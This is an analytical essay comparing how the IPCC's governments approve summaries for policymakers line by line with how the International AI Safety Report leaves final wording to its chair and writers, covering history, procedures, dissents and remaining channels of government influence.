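# Who controls the summary of an international AI assessment: government approval and author control compared

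## What is at stake in who has the last word on a summary?

An international scientific assessment is a report in which appointed experts, usually from many countries, evaluate existing research for policymakers on a question such as how fast the oceans are rising or what the newest AI systems can do. The experts seldom run experiments. They weigh what others have found and state how certain it is. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, define assessments as "formal efforts to assemble selected knowledge" and to publish it in a form meant to help people make decisions. Publication distinguishes an assessment from the advice an official gives a minister in private. Such reports are common. Clark and colleagues put the number at two or three a year between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s on climate change, ozone depletion and acid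 rain alone.

They are also very long. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published its fifth assessment in 2013 and 2014. The volume on impacts took 308 scientists from 70 countries and drew more than 50,000 comments. *The effectiveness of the IPCC communication* (Painter, 2015) quotes researchers in Cambridge who had to condense the whole assessment for business readers and at times found it nearly impossible to get consistent numbers out of its 6,000 pages. The full chapters make up the underlying report, which the authors condense into a summary for policymakers, a short text that states the main findings for governments.

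In 1990 John Houghton, who co-chaired the IPCC's physical-science group, brought government delegates a 40-page document to approve as the panel's first summary for policymakers. Hughes recounts in *The Politics of Approval* that the delegates fought over every line and sometimes every word. The 40 pages became a separate technical summary, and the report's shorter executive summary became the text for policymakers.

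Barkemeyer, Dessai and colleagues (2016), in *Linguistic analysis of IPCC summaries for policymakers and associated coverage*, call the summary the most widely read part of an IPCC report, and Hughes calls it the most circulated, but neither counted readers. Painter did ask readers, but only 30, the vast majority of them in the UK. The five journalists in that group worked mostly from the summaries, alongside the press release, and only some went on to the chapters. Local officials in the east of England also turned most often to the summaries and to the synthesis report, which combines the IPCC's three main volumes. At the Foreign Office, the head of the climate risk team condensed reports from the IPCC and others into a page or two for the minister and UK embassies. Some counterparts in other governments did the same, typically starting from the summaries.

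IPCC summaries are hard to read, which gives officials and journalists good reason to rewrite them, so a minister may read a summary of the summary. Barkemeyer and colleagues scored the summaries and press coverage with the Flesch Reading Ease formula, in which long sentences and long words lower the score. The summaries averaged 20, and tabloid coverage of the same reports averaged 50.

What negotiators read is harder to establish. Hughes describes how sentences and figures from the summary end up in ministers' speeches and then in climate talks. But Hughes also reports that delegates at the 2007 UN climate conference in Bali took up a figure on how to share emission cuts between rich and poor countries that came from page 776 of an IPCC volume, so somebody had read well past the summary. This seems to be rare. IPCC authors themselves expect that, in most cases, only reviewers, peers and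 students will read a whole chapter. Whoever settles the wording of the summary decides what material speechwriters, reporters and advisers work from, and few of their readers will ever check it against the chapters.

### Three bodies and five powers

The IPCC dates from 1988 and has 195 member governments. Its assessments take five to seven years, and the governments approve each summary line by line.

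The International AI Safety Report covers the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, which can do a wide variety of tasks. The UK commissioned the report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the first full edition came out in January 2025. The report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has the final say on the text. An Expert Advisory Panel advises him, with members nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries.

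The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the newest of the three. Its forty experts first met in March 2026, and they must report every year on the impacts, risks and opportunities of AI. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that the panel's independence from governments was disputed from the start.

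"Government involvement" in such bodies can mean at least five things. A government can commission a report, nominate people to work on it, comment on drafts, approve the wording, and endorse or reject the finished report.

Commissioning a report already gives governments influence over its content. IPCC governments decide whether there will be a report at all and agree its outline. De Pryck, who observed the panel's plenary meetings from 2014 to 2022, notes in *Governmental Approval* that some governments have objected to terms such as "fossil fuel" at the outline stage. Governments also have influence through nominations, since they nominate authors for the IPCC and the advisers for the AI report.

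When governments can only comment on a draft, the authors decide what to change, but the comments can still affect the text. IPCC authors use written comments to predict what governments will resist, and De Pryck observes that they may censor themselves as a result. The AI report's advisers can also comment, and can record a dissent. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) mentions one from the Irish representative, who found the tone of the interim edition too negative. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) page overstates the authors' independence when it says there was no government influence over the content. Governments lacked control over the content, but the same page says that the chair and writers considered all feedback and used it where needed.

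The power to approve a summary gives governments at least a large share of control over it. Under line-by-line approval, delegates discuss every sentence and agree on it by consensus, with the authors in the room, so a sentence that enough delegates reject will not survive as written. But De Pryck reports that the IPCC could not change a statement against its authors' will without drawing severe criticism. For the underlying report, the IPCC uses a lighter process called acceptance, in which governments agree to the whole text without going through it line by line.

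Endorsement comes after the text is final, and people easily confuse it with approval. In 2018, the United States joined in approving the summary of the IPCC's special report on 1.5 °C of warming, but had a statement added to the meeting record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the UN climate conference later that year, it sided with Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report.

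Governments commission reports from the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, supply it with data and review its drafts, but they do not approve the text. Pouget and colleagues point out that the UN General Assembly still passes resolutions acknowledging the reports, which helps their standing. They say this was easier for radiation than it would be for AI because the science is fairly stable, the committee has only thirty-one member countries, and it avoids economic benefits and safety standards.

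The two models differ over whether governments must approve the summary's wording. The IPCC and the AI report both let governments commission, nominate and comment, and no procedure can stop a government from praising or ignoring a report once it is out. Under author control, the alternative to approval, the chair and authors decide the final text and governments can at most comment on it.

### How to judge a procedure

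Most writing on what makes an assessment effective starts from salience, credibility and legitimacy. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), David Cash and colleagues argued that efforts to apply science to decisions are more likely to work when the information has all three qualities at once. A longer working paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), develops the idea from a simple case with one scientist and one decision maker. The scientist has to know what the decision maker needs to find out, or the answer will be useless, so the information needs salience, or relevance to a choice someone faces. If a second scientist disagrees with the first, the decision maker has to choose whom to believe, so credibility matters too, meaning whether the information seems scientifically sound. If a second decision maker with other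 interests then joins, both will ask whether the process is legitimate, meaning whether it treated them fairly.

Cash and colleagues hold that an assessment can fail if it falls below a threshold on any one of the three qualities, even if it does well on the other two. Their example of missing salience is the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which answered questions that had little interest for its intended readers, the parties to the UN biodiversity treaty. Their example of missing legitimacy is the early IPCC, where participants from developing countries complained that the process lacked their scientists and perspectives. Improving one quality can also weaken another. Involving officials can make an assessment more relevant and seem fairer, but it can also make the science look politically influenced. This tradeoff closely resembles the dispute over approval, although Cash and colleagues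 studied water management, farm research, El Niño forecasts and fisheries.

All three words describe impressions, which makes them hard to use for comparing procedures. Clark and colleagues are explicit that these are users' judgements about an assessment, and that different users will judge the same report differently. People who cannot check the science themselves rely on proxies, such as who took part and which organisation ran the assessment. Users can therefore find a summary fully credible even if it leaves out a good deal. Comparing approval with author control requires narrower terms.

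Candour is how fully and plainly a summary states what the evidence supports, including findings governments would rather not read. Unlike credibility, it does not depend on reputation, because anyone can compare the summary with the underlying report. In practice, only researchers in the field are able to do this, and the readers who need candour are those who will never read the report itself.

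A report is legitimate, in roughly the sense Cash and colleagues use, when governments and others accept that it was fairly produced and is entitled to be heard. The people who produce an assessment seek this acceptance first from governments, and they have the most work to do with governments whose scientists had little part in the writing. Many governments are in this position. By Hughes's count, 14 countries supplied 60% of the authors who drafted the summaries in the IPCC's two most recent assessments, and the United States, Germany and the UK alone supplied 34%.

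Uptake is how much policymakers (ministers, their officials, negotiators and regulators) know about the findings and use them. It includes most of what Cash and colleagues mean by salience, since people rarely use findings that are irrelevant to their decisions. It also depends on speed, because a report that arrives after a decision cannot inform it. A report can be legitimate and still have little uptake. Painter cites interviews with policymakers in Spain that suggested the IPCC's reports had high credibility and legitimacy there but little influence on local policy. Uptake is also the hardest of the three to observe. Work by Steve Yearley and colleagues, which Painter also cites, found that little is known about how governments use the IPCC's output, even in countries friendly to it, such as the UK and Norway.

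### The case for each model

The case for approval is that governments find it hard to disown what they have agreed to. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that all governments had approved the latest report and so had "full ownership of its contents". If that is right, a delegate who accepts a sentence in an IPCC meeting makes it awkward for colleagues to dispute the same sentence in treaty talks. Pouget and colleagues add that the bargaining is valuable in itself, because participants go on to take part in other negotiations and in policymaking at home. Approval also gives a formal say to countries that supply few authors. De Pryck finds that most of the delegates' comments make the text clearer, and that some give the authors a needed reality check. On this view, governments should contest approved findings less, and use them more, than equally good findings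 they did not help word. This gain should outweigh the time approval takes and any bluntness the text loses.

The case for author control is that scientists who need nobody's consent can publish findings a government would have struck out, and publish them while they are still current. Pouget and colleagues want the UN to run a process like the IPCC's, but they also want a separate yearly report on advanced AI under the editorial control of independent academics, because they expect a government-run process to be too slow for the subject and too open to politics. They think author control would make the most difference where the evidence is thinnest, for instance in forecasts, which governments could easily politicise if they helped draft them. Without government approval, the report's legitimacy would have to come from the authors' standing, a broad choice of advisers and a fair hearing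 for comments. If this argument is right, summaries under author control should be quicker and plainer than negotiated ones, and governments should still pay attention to them. It would be wrong if authors toned down their findings anyway to keep governments friendly, or if ministers felt free to ignore a text they had never agreed to.

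## How does line-by-line approval work at the IPCC?

The IPCC had no rule on line-by-line approval when it started work, and it took about five years to write one. In February 1989 its physical-science group, Working Group I, proposed summarising the first assessment for policymakers. Authors, delegates from 35 countries, environmental groups, and oil and coal industry representatives met for three days to approve the summary. Some accounts cited in *The Politics of Approval* describe the meeting as collegial, but that is hard to reconcile with the fight over Houghton's 40 pages.

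The next attempt went worse. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chair, had written an overview of all three volumes of the assessment, and the governments would not approve it. The American delegation wanted more emphasis on uncertainty. The Soviet delegation wanted caveats and a mention of possible benefits to farming, and the Brazilians brought a new study that disputed the report's account of tropical deforestation. The meeting ended a day late, at four in the morning, after most of the delegates had left their seats to shout at each other on the podium. The text they settled for was mostly extracts from Working Group I's summary, plus the less contentious conclusions of the other two groups.

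In 1991 governments agreed in writing that the IPCC should do its best to reach consensus and should record differing views on request. By 1993 they had added "final line-by-line approval" of each summary by the working group responsible, after governments had reviewed and could comment on the draft. Lobbyists could at first propose wording, but they lost that chance during the second assessment, when a co-chair of Working Group I asked them to leave the discussion to governments.

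In a fact sheet, the IPCC describes line-by-line approval as a dialogue between the governments that will use a report and the scientists who write it. It says this dialogue makes the summary clearer and gives the report authority. The early quarrels suggest that governments also wanted a say over every line because they were working out their positions on climate change, and a summary that put numbers on deforestation or past emissions could help or hurt them in negotiations. Hughes argues that approval sessions resemble treaty talks because both decide what will count as the scientific basis for collective action. De Pryck notes that few other international bodies give member states this much control over what they publish.

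### Approval, adoption and acceptance

Governments review only some IPCC publications line by line. The IPCC's rules of procedure (IPCC, 2013) set out three forms of consent.

| Form of consent | What governments do | Which documents |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Discuss and agree the text line by line | Every summary for policymakers |
| Adoption | Agree the text section by section, roughly a page at a time | The longer part of the synthesis report; overview chapters of reports on how to measure emissions |
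| Acceptance | Agree that the whole is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing its lines | The full volumes, with their chapters and technical summaries |

A full volume must carry a notice that it was accepted by the working group "but not approved in detail". The lead authors remain responsible for their chapters.

Governments scrutinize the synthesis report most closely, since they approve its summary and also adopt the 30 to 50 pages behind it. They go through the summary first. The authors then change the longer text wherever it no longer matches the summary, and bring it back for adoption.

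Governments consent to each of the three main volumes in two steps. The working group, in which every member government can sit, approves the summary and accepts the chapters. The full Panel, made up of the same governments, then accepts the result. It can note substantial disagreements but cannot change the summary, because every government has already had the chance to speak.

### From the government draft to the session

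Working Group III assesses mitigation, or ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions and remove the gases from the atmosphere. Its 2022 summary condensed 3,675 pages, according to *Summary of the 56th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton, Davenport and colleagues, 2022). That paper covered the approval for the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service on environmental talks.

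The working group's two co-chairs, Jim Skea and Priyadarshi Shukla, were responsible for the drafts. By convention, two authors from each chapter join the drafting team. Co-chairs look for authors who can summarise and speak with confidence, because they will later have to defend the text in front of delegates.

Governments first saw a version of the summary early in 2021, when they and outside experts reviewed the second draft of the whole report. Forty-one governments commented on that draft, according to an IPCC press release (2021). In a letter dated 26 November, the IPCC (2021) invited governments to comment in writing on a later draft, the government review draft, between 29 November 2021 and 30 January 2022. This nine-week period was one week longer than the required minimum.

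The letter also said that a useful comment proposes specific wording, cites the passage in the underlying report that supports the change, and helps keep the messages short. Governments also received the chapters, but only for information. Each government had to combine its comments into a single set, in English, on the spreadsheet provided, or the IPCC would send them back. In January the authors held webinars to explain the draft and hear informal reactions. The IPCC publishes the comments once a report is final, and for this review it told governments it would name them.

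Hughes reports that authors usually have about two weeks to redraft after they receive the collected comments, and that they do the most intensive work at the venue in the last few days. Chairs think carefully about when to release the new draft, because delegates who get it early have time to study the text and harden their positions, but a late release means the session opens with complaints. Delegates have often received it only a day or even an hour in advance. For the mitigation summary, the IPCC (2022) promised delegates in its guidance that they would get the draft at least 48 hours ahead, with a second copy showing every change since the government review.

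### The approval session

An approval session normally lasts about five days. Because of the pandemic, the 2022 session took place online, and the IPCC allowed two weeks for it, from 21 March to 1 April. Skea chaired it. Shukla, the other co-chair, was ill, so two vice-chairs of the working group took turns filling in.

Delegates see the text on a screen, where colours mark its status. Yellow text is under discussion, and green text has the plenary's approval. Pink text is waiting for a smaller group, and cyan text has been agreed by such a group but not yet by the plenary. In 2022 the co-chairs opened the summary for discussion in packages, each with a headline statement and the paragraphs, figures and tables that support it. Delegates had to approve the supporting material before the headline.

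Delegates had three minutes each to ask for changes. One draft sentence called the rise in emissions since 2010 "the highest absolute decadal increase recorded in human history". China pointed out that the records only began in 1970, and after a long discussion the plenary approved "the highest increase in average decadal emissions on record".

When a dispute drags on, the chair moves it out of the plenary. If only a few delegations are unhappy, they usually go into a huddle, an informal talk that a vice-chair runs at the back of the hall or in a corridor. If many are, the chair sets up a contact group, which has a room and a schedule and can last for days. Two government delegates usually lead it, one from a developed and one from a developing country. Authors attend both kinds of meeting. Neither meeting can approve anything, but by custom the governments that took part do not object when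 the result comes back to the plenary.

A government that was not in a contact group can still object to the text the group agreed. In 2022, one contact group agreed to describe emissions by world region instead of by "developed" and "developing" countries. Bolivia, which had not been in the group, opposed the new text in plenary, with support from India, China, South Africa, Ecuador and Egypt. The matter went to a huddle, and the approved wording left the regional numbers out of the paragraph and referred readers to a figure.

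Governments approve the text by consensus rather than by vote. De Pryck observes that an item closes when no delegate asks for the floor, which means that everyone is willing to let it stand, whether or not they like it. If consensus proves impossible, governments can have their differing views recorded. The rules require disagreements about science to be recorded in the document itself, for instance in a footnote, and disagreements about policy or procedure in the report of the meeting. In practice, few governments want the summary to name them as dissenters, so they generally ask for their views to go in the meeting report instead. In 2022 India announced a formal reservation about how a figure presented global emissions from 1990 to 2019, but the working group still approved the figure.

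A lone objector can slow a summary down but won't necessarily stop it. The number of objectors matters more. In De Pryck's flowchart of the process, the session notes the disagreement if a few delegations still object at the end, and deletes the passage if many do.

The session took longer than planned. At the halfway point, on 28 March, delegates had approved 3% of the text, compared with 22% and 10% for the other two working groups at the same stage. With one day left, they had finished less than a fifth of their work. Skea told them the session felt more like an academic seminar than an approval. From 00:00 UTC on Sunday 3 April, the co-chairs ran the meeting in four-hour cycles, with three hours of plenary and one hour of rest. Delegates agreed the last of the text at about 7:30 pm UTC that day, in the sixth plenary in a row.

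Bose and Bomzan, who followed the talks for the Third World Network, give 3 April as the date of approval in *IPCC report on ‘Mitigation of Climate Change’ adopted after intense wrangling* (2022). But the working group formally approved the summary the next morning, after delegates had checked a clean copy. It accepted the chapters at the same meeting, and the Panel then accepted both.

### How far the authors can refuse

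A consistency rule protects the authors. When a working group approves a summary, it declares that the summary is consistent with the factual material in the full report. The lead authors in charge of the chapters "should be consulted" to ensure this, but the rules do not state that they must consent.

Authors have power in the approval session because only they can tell delegates with authority what the chapters support. India wanted the 2022 summary to mention the role of national governments in cross-border partnerships, and the authors declined because nothing in the chapter supported it. They gave Saudi Arabia a similar answer when it asked to include the social costs of the COVID-19 pandemic. Chairs tend to take the authors' side on such points. At the 2023 session on the synthesis report, Ecuador questioned the label "high confidence" on a sentence about recent warming. The IPCC's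 chair, Hoesung Lee, replied that such labels were for the authors to decide, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023).

The rule that the summary must not contradict the chapters comes close to a veto over additions. It is much weaker against cuts, because omitting a finding contradicts nothing in them. It also does not prevent vague wording. The draft of the 2022 summary credited "many" international agreements with stimulating low-carbon investment. India and Saudi Arabia wanted "some", which is true whenever "many" is. Governments can also agree among themselves to delete a disputed passage, as they did with a figure on investment in 2022.

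Authors who want to save a passage have to persuade the delegates or threaten to leave. The philosopher John Broome, an author of the 2014 synthesis report, recalled that governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, the delegates became more cooperative, and the two sides reached a deal the next day. The threat worked because a summary without its authors would have embarrassed everyone. It is hard to imagine authors threatening to resign over every sentence. At the close of the 2022 session, the European Union said that authors should have the last word and called on the IPCC to improve on this next time, which suggests that authors did not already have it.

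### Changing the chapters to match

Once governments have approved a summary, the authors may change the chapters to match it. They must list these changes, which IPCC staff call "tricklebacks", for the Panel in writing. Apart from minor editing, they may make no other changes after acceptance.

The list for the mitigation report, the IPCC's *Changes to the Underlying Scientific-Technical Assessment* (2022), is 27 pages long and dated 4 April, the day the Panel accepted the report. Many of the entries are routine. Authors updated numbers, replaced figures with the approved versions, and redrew charts to fit the regional groupings the plenary had chosen. They also renamed the groups of scenarios that the report compares, changing "likely below 2°C" to "limit warming to 2°C (>67%)".

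Other entries changed how a chapter presented the evidence. In chapter 2 the authors changed one rating from "robust evidence, medium agreement" to "medium evidence, high agreement", and raised another statement from medium to high confidence. They also added a paragraph comparing past carbon dioxide emissions with the total that people can emit before warming passes a given limit. Emissions from 1850 to 2019 equal about four fifths of the total for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C. The list describes the paragraph as "required to maintain line of sight" with what the plenary had approved. The paragraph's figures for the remaining budget came from Working Group I's report, so governments had not invented a finding, but the authors had to add the comparison to the chapter after it appeared in the summary.

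The list of tricklebacks shows that some of the session's edits also changed the full report, so Templeton and colleagues were not quite right that the edits applied only to the summary. Their advice to read the full report is still mostly sound. But tricklebacks complicate any test of candour that compares the published summary with the published chapters, because the authors have already reconciled the two texts. A fairer test compares the summary with the chapters as they stood before the session. For the mitigation report, the IPCC's *Downloads* page provides the final draft, the governments' comments and the authors' responses.

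### Who can take part

Any member government may attend an approval session, but Hughes counts an average of only 111 at the sessions on the synthesis reports. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one of these sessions, 104 had a single delegate. One person cannot attend the plenary and a contact group at once, or work through several nights without relief. An experienced delegate told Hughes that a country needs three or four people, "maybe five", with the right mix of expertise.

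A few delegations speak most often. Hughes counted how often the Earth Negotiations Bulletin mentioned each government in its reports on the three working-group sessions of the sixth assessment. The EU and its member countries, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States accounted for 59% of the interventions. This is a rough measure because the Bulletin's writers do not record every remark. Delegation size explains only part of the difference. Japan has sent the largest delegations, averaging 15 people, but spoke far less than India, which has averaged fewer than three. Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago together made 6% of the interventions, a large share for three small island states with few officials. Saint Kitts and Nevis had help at the synthesis session, where three of its four registered delegates came from Climate Analytics, a research organisation.

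Preparation probably matters as much as delegation size. A delegate who wants to change a sentence has to argue from the chapters or the rules, and wealthier governments get specialists in several ministries to read the draft beforehand. In an IPCC survey published in 2009, nearly a third of respondents from developing countries and former communist economies had not carried out a government review of any product of the third or fourth assessment, compared with an eighth of those from developed countries. The first group had only 19 respondents, and governments that lacked the capacity to review a draft may well have skipped the survey too.

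Language adds to the difficulty. Interpreters work only in the plenary, so the contact groups and huddles where delegates and authors work out the hardest passages are held in English.

Approval sessions can also exhaust delegates. When the co-chairs added a fourth plenary to a single day in 2022, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, China, Ecuador and South Africa objected, many of them citing exhaustion. Tanzania, Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago supported the extra session along with the UK and Japan, so the dispute was not simply between poor and rich countries. The hours were hardest for delegates in the Pacific, because the interpreters and support staff were in Europe and most of the work took place during the Pacific night. At the close, Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jamaica both spoke about how hard the session had been for small delegations.

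The problem persisted when delegates met in person. The 2023 session on the synthesis report, in Interlaken, Switzerland, ran two full days over. By Saturday night, many delegates who could not change their travel plans had gone home, including many from developing countries. "The ones struggling the most are the ones that are leaving," said one of those who remained, close to tears. The plenary finished on Sunday evening. Governments whose delegates had left could not object to anything that passed that day, and silence counts as agreement.

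## How does the International AI Safety Report keep the wording with its authors?

The International AI Safety Report has no government approval session, and its chair, Yoshua Bengio, decides the final wording. Bengio names the IPCC as the project's inspiration in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The project copied the IPCC's broad international membership but not its government veto.

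The report's mandate is a one-page statement, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), issued at the Bletchley Park summit. Under its terms, the UK would supply a secretariat and representatives of the participating countries would advise Bengio. The statement left open what would happen if they disagreed with him, but the UK settled this in rules it published three months later.

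### The rules of February 2024

The rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) give the chair the final decision on the report's scope, who writes it, and its content, "including wording in the final version". The chair also appoints senior advisers to support the writers. Governments nominate the IPCC's authors but have no formal say in who drafts this report.

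Governments choose the Expert Advisory Panel, which must meet at least twice during each report to give feedback on drafts. The chair runs the meetings. If members disagree about the content, the chair and the secretariat try to bring them to a consensus, and if that fails, the chair decides. The panel then sees a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

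Failure to reach consensus therefore does not hold up the report. At the IPCC, the more delegations object to a passage, the more likely it is to be changed or removed. Under the AI report's rules, thirty objecting nominees have no more formal power than one, although a chair who overruled all thirty might have trouble recruiting a panel for the next edition.

The rules also lack several of the IPCC's safeguards. The chair does not have to answer comments or publish them, so outsiders may not learn what a nominee asked for. No one is required to check that the summary agrees with the chapters.

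The report must also state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree, so an objector's disagreement can go into the text itself. The 2024 interim edition reported that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. A nominee on either side of that argument could find their view in the summary. The rule is less useful for complaints about tone or omitted subjects.

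### Revisions and dissents

The UK wrote the rules for the two versions of the first report, published in May 2024 and January 2025. The rules call for a review before any further reports, but there is little sign that anyone carried one out. They are posted on the UK government's page *International AI Safety Report* (2024). Up to July 2025, the only change recorded there was a new list of panel members, and the page still described the option of noting a dissent. The 2026 edition's account of its process mentions no new rules and broadly follows the old ones, so the project seems to have kept the rules from its first year.

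The UK government says the chair and the panel agreed to those rules, but Pouget and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the UK had set the procedures unilaterally. Both could be true if the UK drafted the rules and the panel then accepted them. Pouget's co-author Kwan Yee Ng was also in the report's writing group, so the 2024 account probably drew on some inside knowledge.

At least one panel member has used the right to dissent. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), has a page headed "Differing views" with two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, a state research funder. One is the complaint about negative tone, which Seoighe feared would make readers think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did, and so lead policymakers to take the report less seriously. In the other, Seoighe asked for future editions to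 cover the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the information people rely on, along with regulations that might help. Seoighe also called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission.

The dissents appeared on page 86, after the conclusion and a note from the chair, where few ministers were likely to find them. They may still have influenced the full edition. That edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), states near the front that in most applications AI "helps individuals and organisations be more effective". The interim edition's introductory page had no such sentence. The change would have suited Seoighe, but other reviewers may have asked for it too.

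The 2025 and 2026 editions list no section of differing views in their contents, though a dissent could also appear in a footnote. Nominees may have been satisfied with the later drafts, or they may have seen little point in adding a note at the back. They may also have been reluctant to be named, since the interim edition printed Seoighe's name and country above each dissent, and IPCC governments have shown that they dislike appearing in a report as dissenters.

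### "Technical feedback only"

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the latest edition that the panel "provided technical feedback only". The January 2025 edition had no such sentence beside its list of panel members, but one had appeared by October 2025 in *First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a shorter report published between editions. In 2024, Bengio had thanked the panel for helping to shape the report's scope and for commenting on the draft. The description of the panel's role has narrowed since then, though the role itself may not have changed.

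The next sentence in the 2026 edition states that the report and its panel do not endorse "any particular policy or regulatory approach". This does not address whether governments endorse the report. The disclaimer after the list of contributors is more relevant to that question. It states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government that supported it.

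Until October 2025 the disclaimer stated that the report did not represent these people's views. A month later, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) softened this by adding the word "necessarily". Both versions give the chair "ultimate responsibility", so Bengio answers for a text that may not match his own opinions, while the governments answer for none of it. A government therefore risks little by sending a nominee, and nobody can hold it to the findings on the grounds that its nominee sat on the panel.

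The 2026 edition also states that the writing team, under the chair's leadership, "jointly had full discretion" over the content. The 2024 rules give the final decision to the chair alone. The more than thirty writers presumably settle most sentences among themselves, with the chair deciding when they or the panel cannot agree.

### Who decides the short texts

The IPCC has a separate procedure for its summaries for policymakers. The AI report's executive summary serves a similar purpose, but the 2024 rules do not mention summaries. The chair has the same authority over the summary's content as over the chapters, and the panel holds no separate meeting to go through it. The project has also published other short texts.

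| Short text | When it appeared | Who decides the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | In every edition; ten pages in January 2025, three in 2026 | Chair and writers |
| Highlights, key findings or key developments | In every edition, in a page or two of bullet points | Chair and writers |
| Key Updates | October and November 2025, between editions | Chair and writers, after panel feedback |
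| Chair's notes | May 2024 and January 2025 | Bengio, writing in the first person |
| Ministers' forewords | In every edition | The ministers who sign them |

Bengio explained the Key Updates by the speed of the field, in which significant changes can happen within months or even weeks.

The chair's note of January 2025 shows how quickly one person can act. The writers had finished on 5 December 2024. OpenAI then released early test results for a new model, o3, which did far better than earlier models on hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio, the chair, added a two-page note at the front. He told readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the authors wrote their risk assessments, and admitted that he was among the experts who had thought one of the results out of reach. He also mentioned a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that same month. The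 rules require the chair to show the panel a near-final version, but they do not require another review if he adds something afterwards.

In 2025 the UK also published the executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. No rule covers who checks the translations, though a translation may be the only version many officials read.

### One sentence from draft to print

To see how the steps fit together, suppose the writers draft this sentence for the chapter on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: "Once a developer has released a dangerous open-weight model, nobody can recall it."

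Outside specialists read the chapter first. One points out that a developer can at least stop distributing the model, but the writers keep the sentence because existing copies would still work.

The whole draft then goes to the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society at the same stage. For the 2026 edition, the company reviewers included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A nominee from a country whose companies release many open models wants the word "dangerous" removed and a mention added of how open models help researchers find flaws. A reviewer from a civil society group wants the warning made stronger.

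The secretariat collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. The writers find good evidence for the point about research, so they add a clause on it. They keep "dangerous" because the sentence would no longer be about a risk without it.

The nominee raises the matter again at a panel meeting. Bengio, who is chairing, suggests "a model that later proves dangerous". Several members like this, but the nominee does not. Since there is no consensus, Bengio decides on the new wording.

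When the near-final version arrives, she can accept the sentence or ask for a note recording her view, but she cannot delay publication. If the sentence also appears in the executive summary, it has gone through the same steps there at the same time.

The nominee lost the argument but got a new clause and a milder phrase. Panel members probably exert most of their influence this way, well before the chair has to make a formal decision. Busy writers find it easier to accept a true caveat that takes little effort to add than to argue about it.

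### Where governments still have a hold

Governments decide who sits on the panel, and the chair has to work with the people they send. The UK government's July 2025 list, *International AI Safety Report*, names 28 national nominees, about half of whom worked for a ministry or government agency. The others included professors and, for Japan, the chief technology officer of Sony. The Sony executive was already on the panel for the interim edition, from which Bengio had otherwise excluded private-sector input to avoid conflicts of interest. The United States had a Commerce Department lawyer on the July list but was no longer among the nominating countries by the 2026 edition.

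The UK's reason for letting governments nominate panel members is that the members are supposed to share and promote the findings at home. Bengio's reason is that their varied perspectives and careful reading broadened and strengthened the interim report.

The secretariat, which sits in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is a less visible source of influence. Under the 2024 rules it advises the chair on whom to appoint as writers, collates the panel's comments, coordinates the edits that follow, and advises on how to make the report suitable for policymakers. These duties give it no power to decide, but its staff can make an objection look serious or trivial when they summarise it for the writers, and their advice on what suits policymakers can also affect the wording.

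*2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, describes the secretariat's role as operational support. The UK took on the secretariat as host of the first summit, and has agreed with the participating countries to keep it until they find the report a permanent home. The secretariat listed for the 2026 edition included nine people from the UK institute and five from Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. The chair therefore has his own people in the secretariat, which may protect the text from the host government but also gives him even more control over the process.

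The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is involved in the report at several points. In July 2025 its chief scientific adviser held the UK's seat on the panel. Its minister signed a foreword to the 2026 edition, and enquiries about the report go to an address at the department. In the forewords to the 2024 and 2025 editions, Bengio wrote that it was important to him that the UK had agreed the scientists should have complete independence. The editions' accounts of their process don't contradict this. But that independence rests on an agreement with the UK government, which commissioned the work and published the rules it is done under.

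Ministers also get space in the report for views that its authors cannot present as findings, because the rules require authors to stay neutral on policy. In the 2026 edition, for example, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls fair access to computing power and data essential.

The 2024 rules made the first two versions Crown copyright without giving a reason, and the 2026 edition still carries the notice "Crown owned". The UK could not use this ownership to suppress a finding after publication, because it has released the text under the Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt the text with attribution.

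The ban on policy recommendations restricts the authors more than any other rule. They can write that a safeguard often fails, but not that governments should require a better one. According to the mandate, this is because the report should "help to inform" policymaking. Pouget and colleagues, who favour the same restraint, argue that it protects scientific credibility and keeps a report out of global politics.

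The line between a finding and a recommendation is not always clear, and the chair decides where it falls. The interim edition's conclusion cited the precautionary principle as grounds for urgently seeking agreement and for devoting resources to the risks, which is very close to telling governments what to do. If delegates had been approving the text line by line, one of them would surely have objected.

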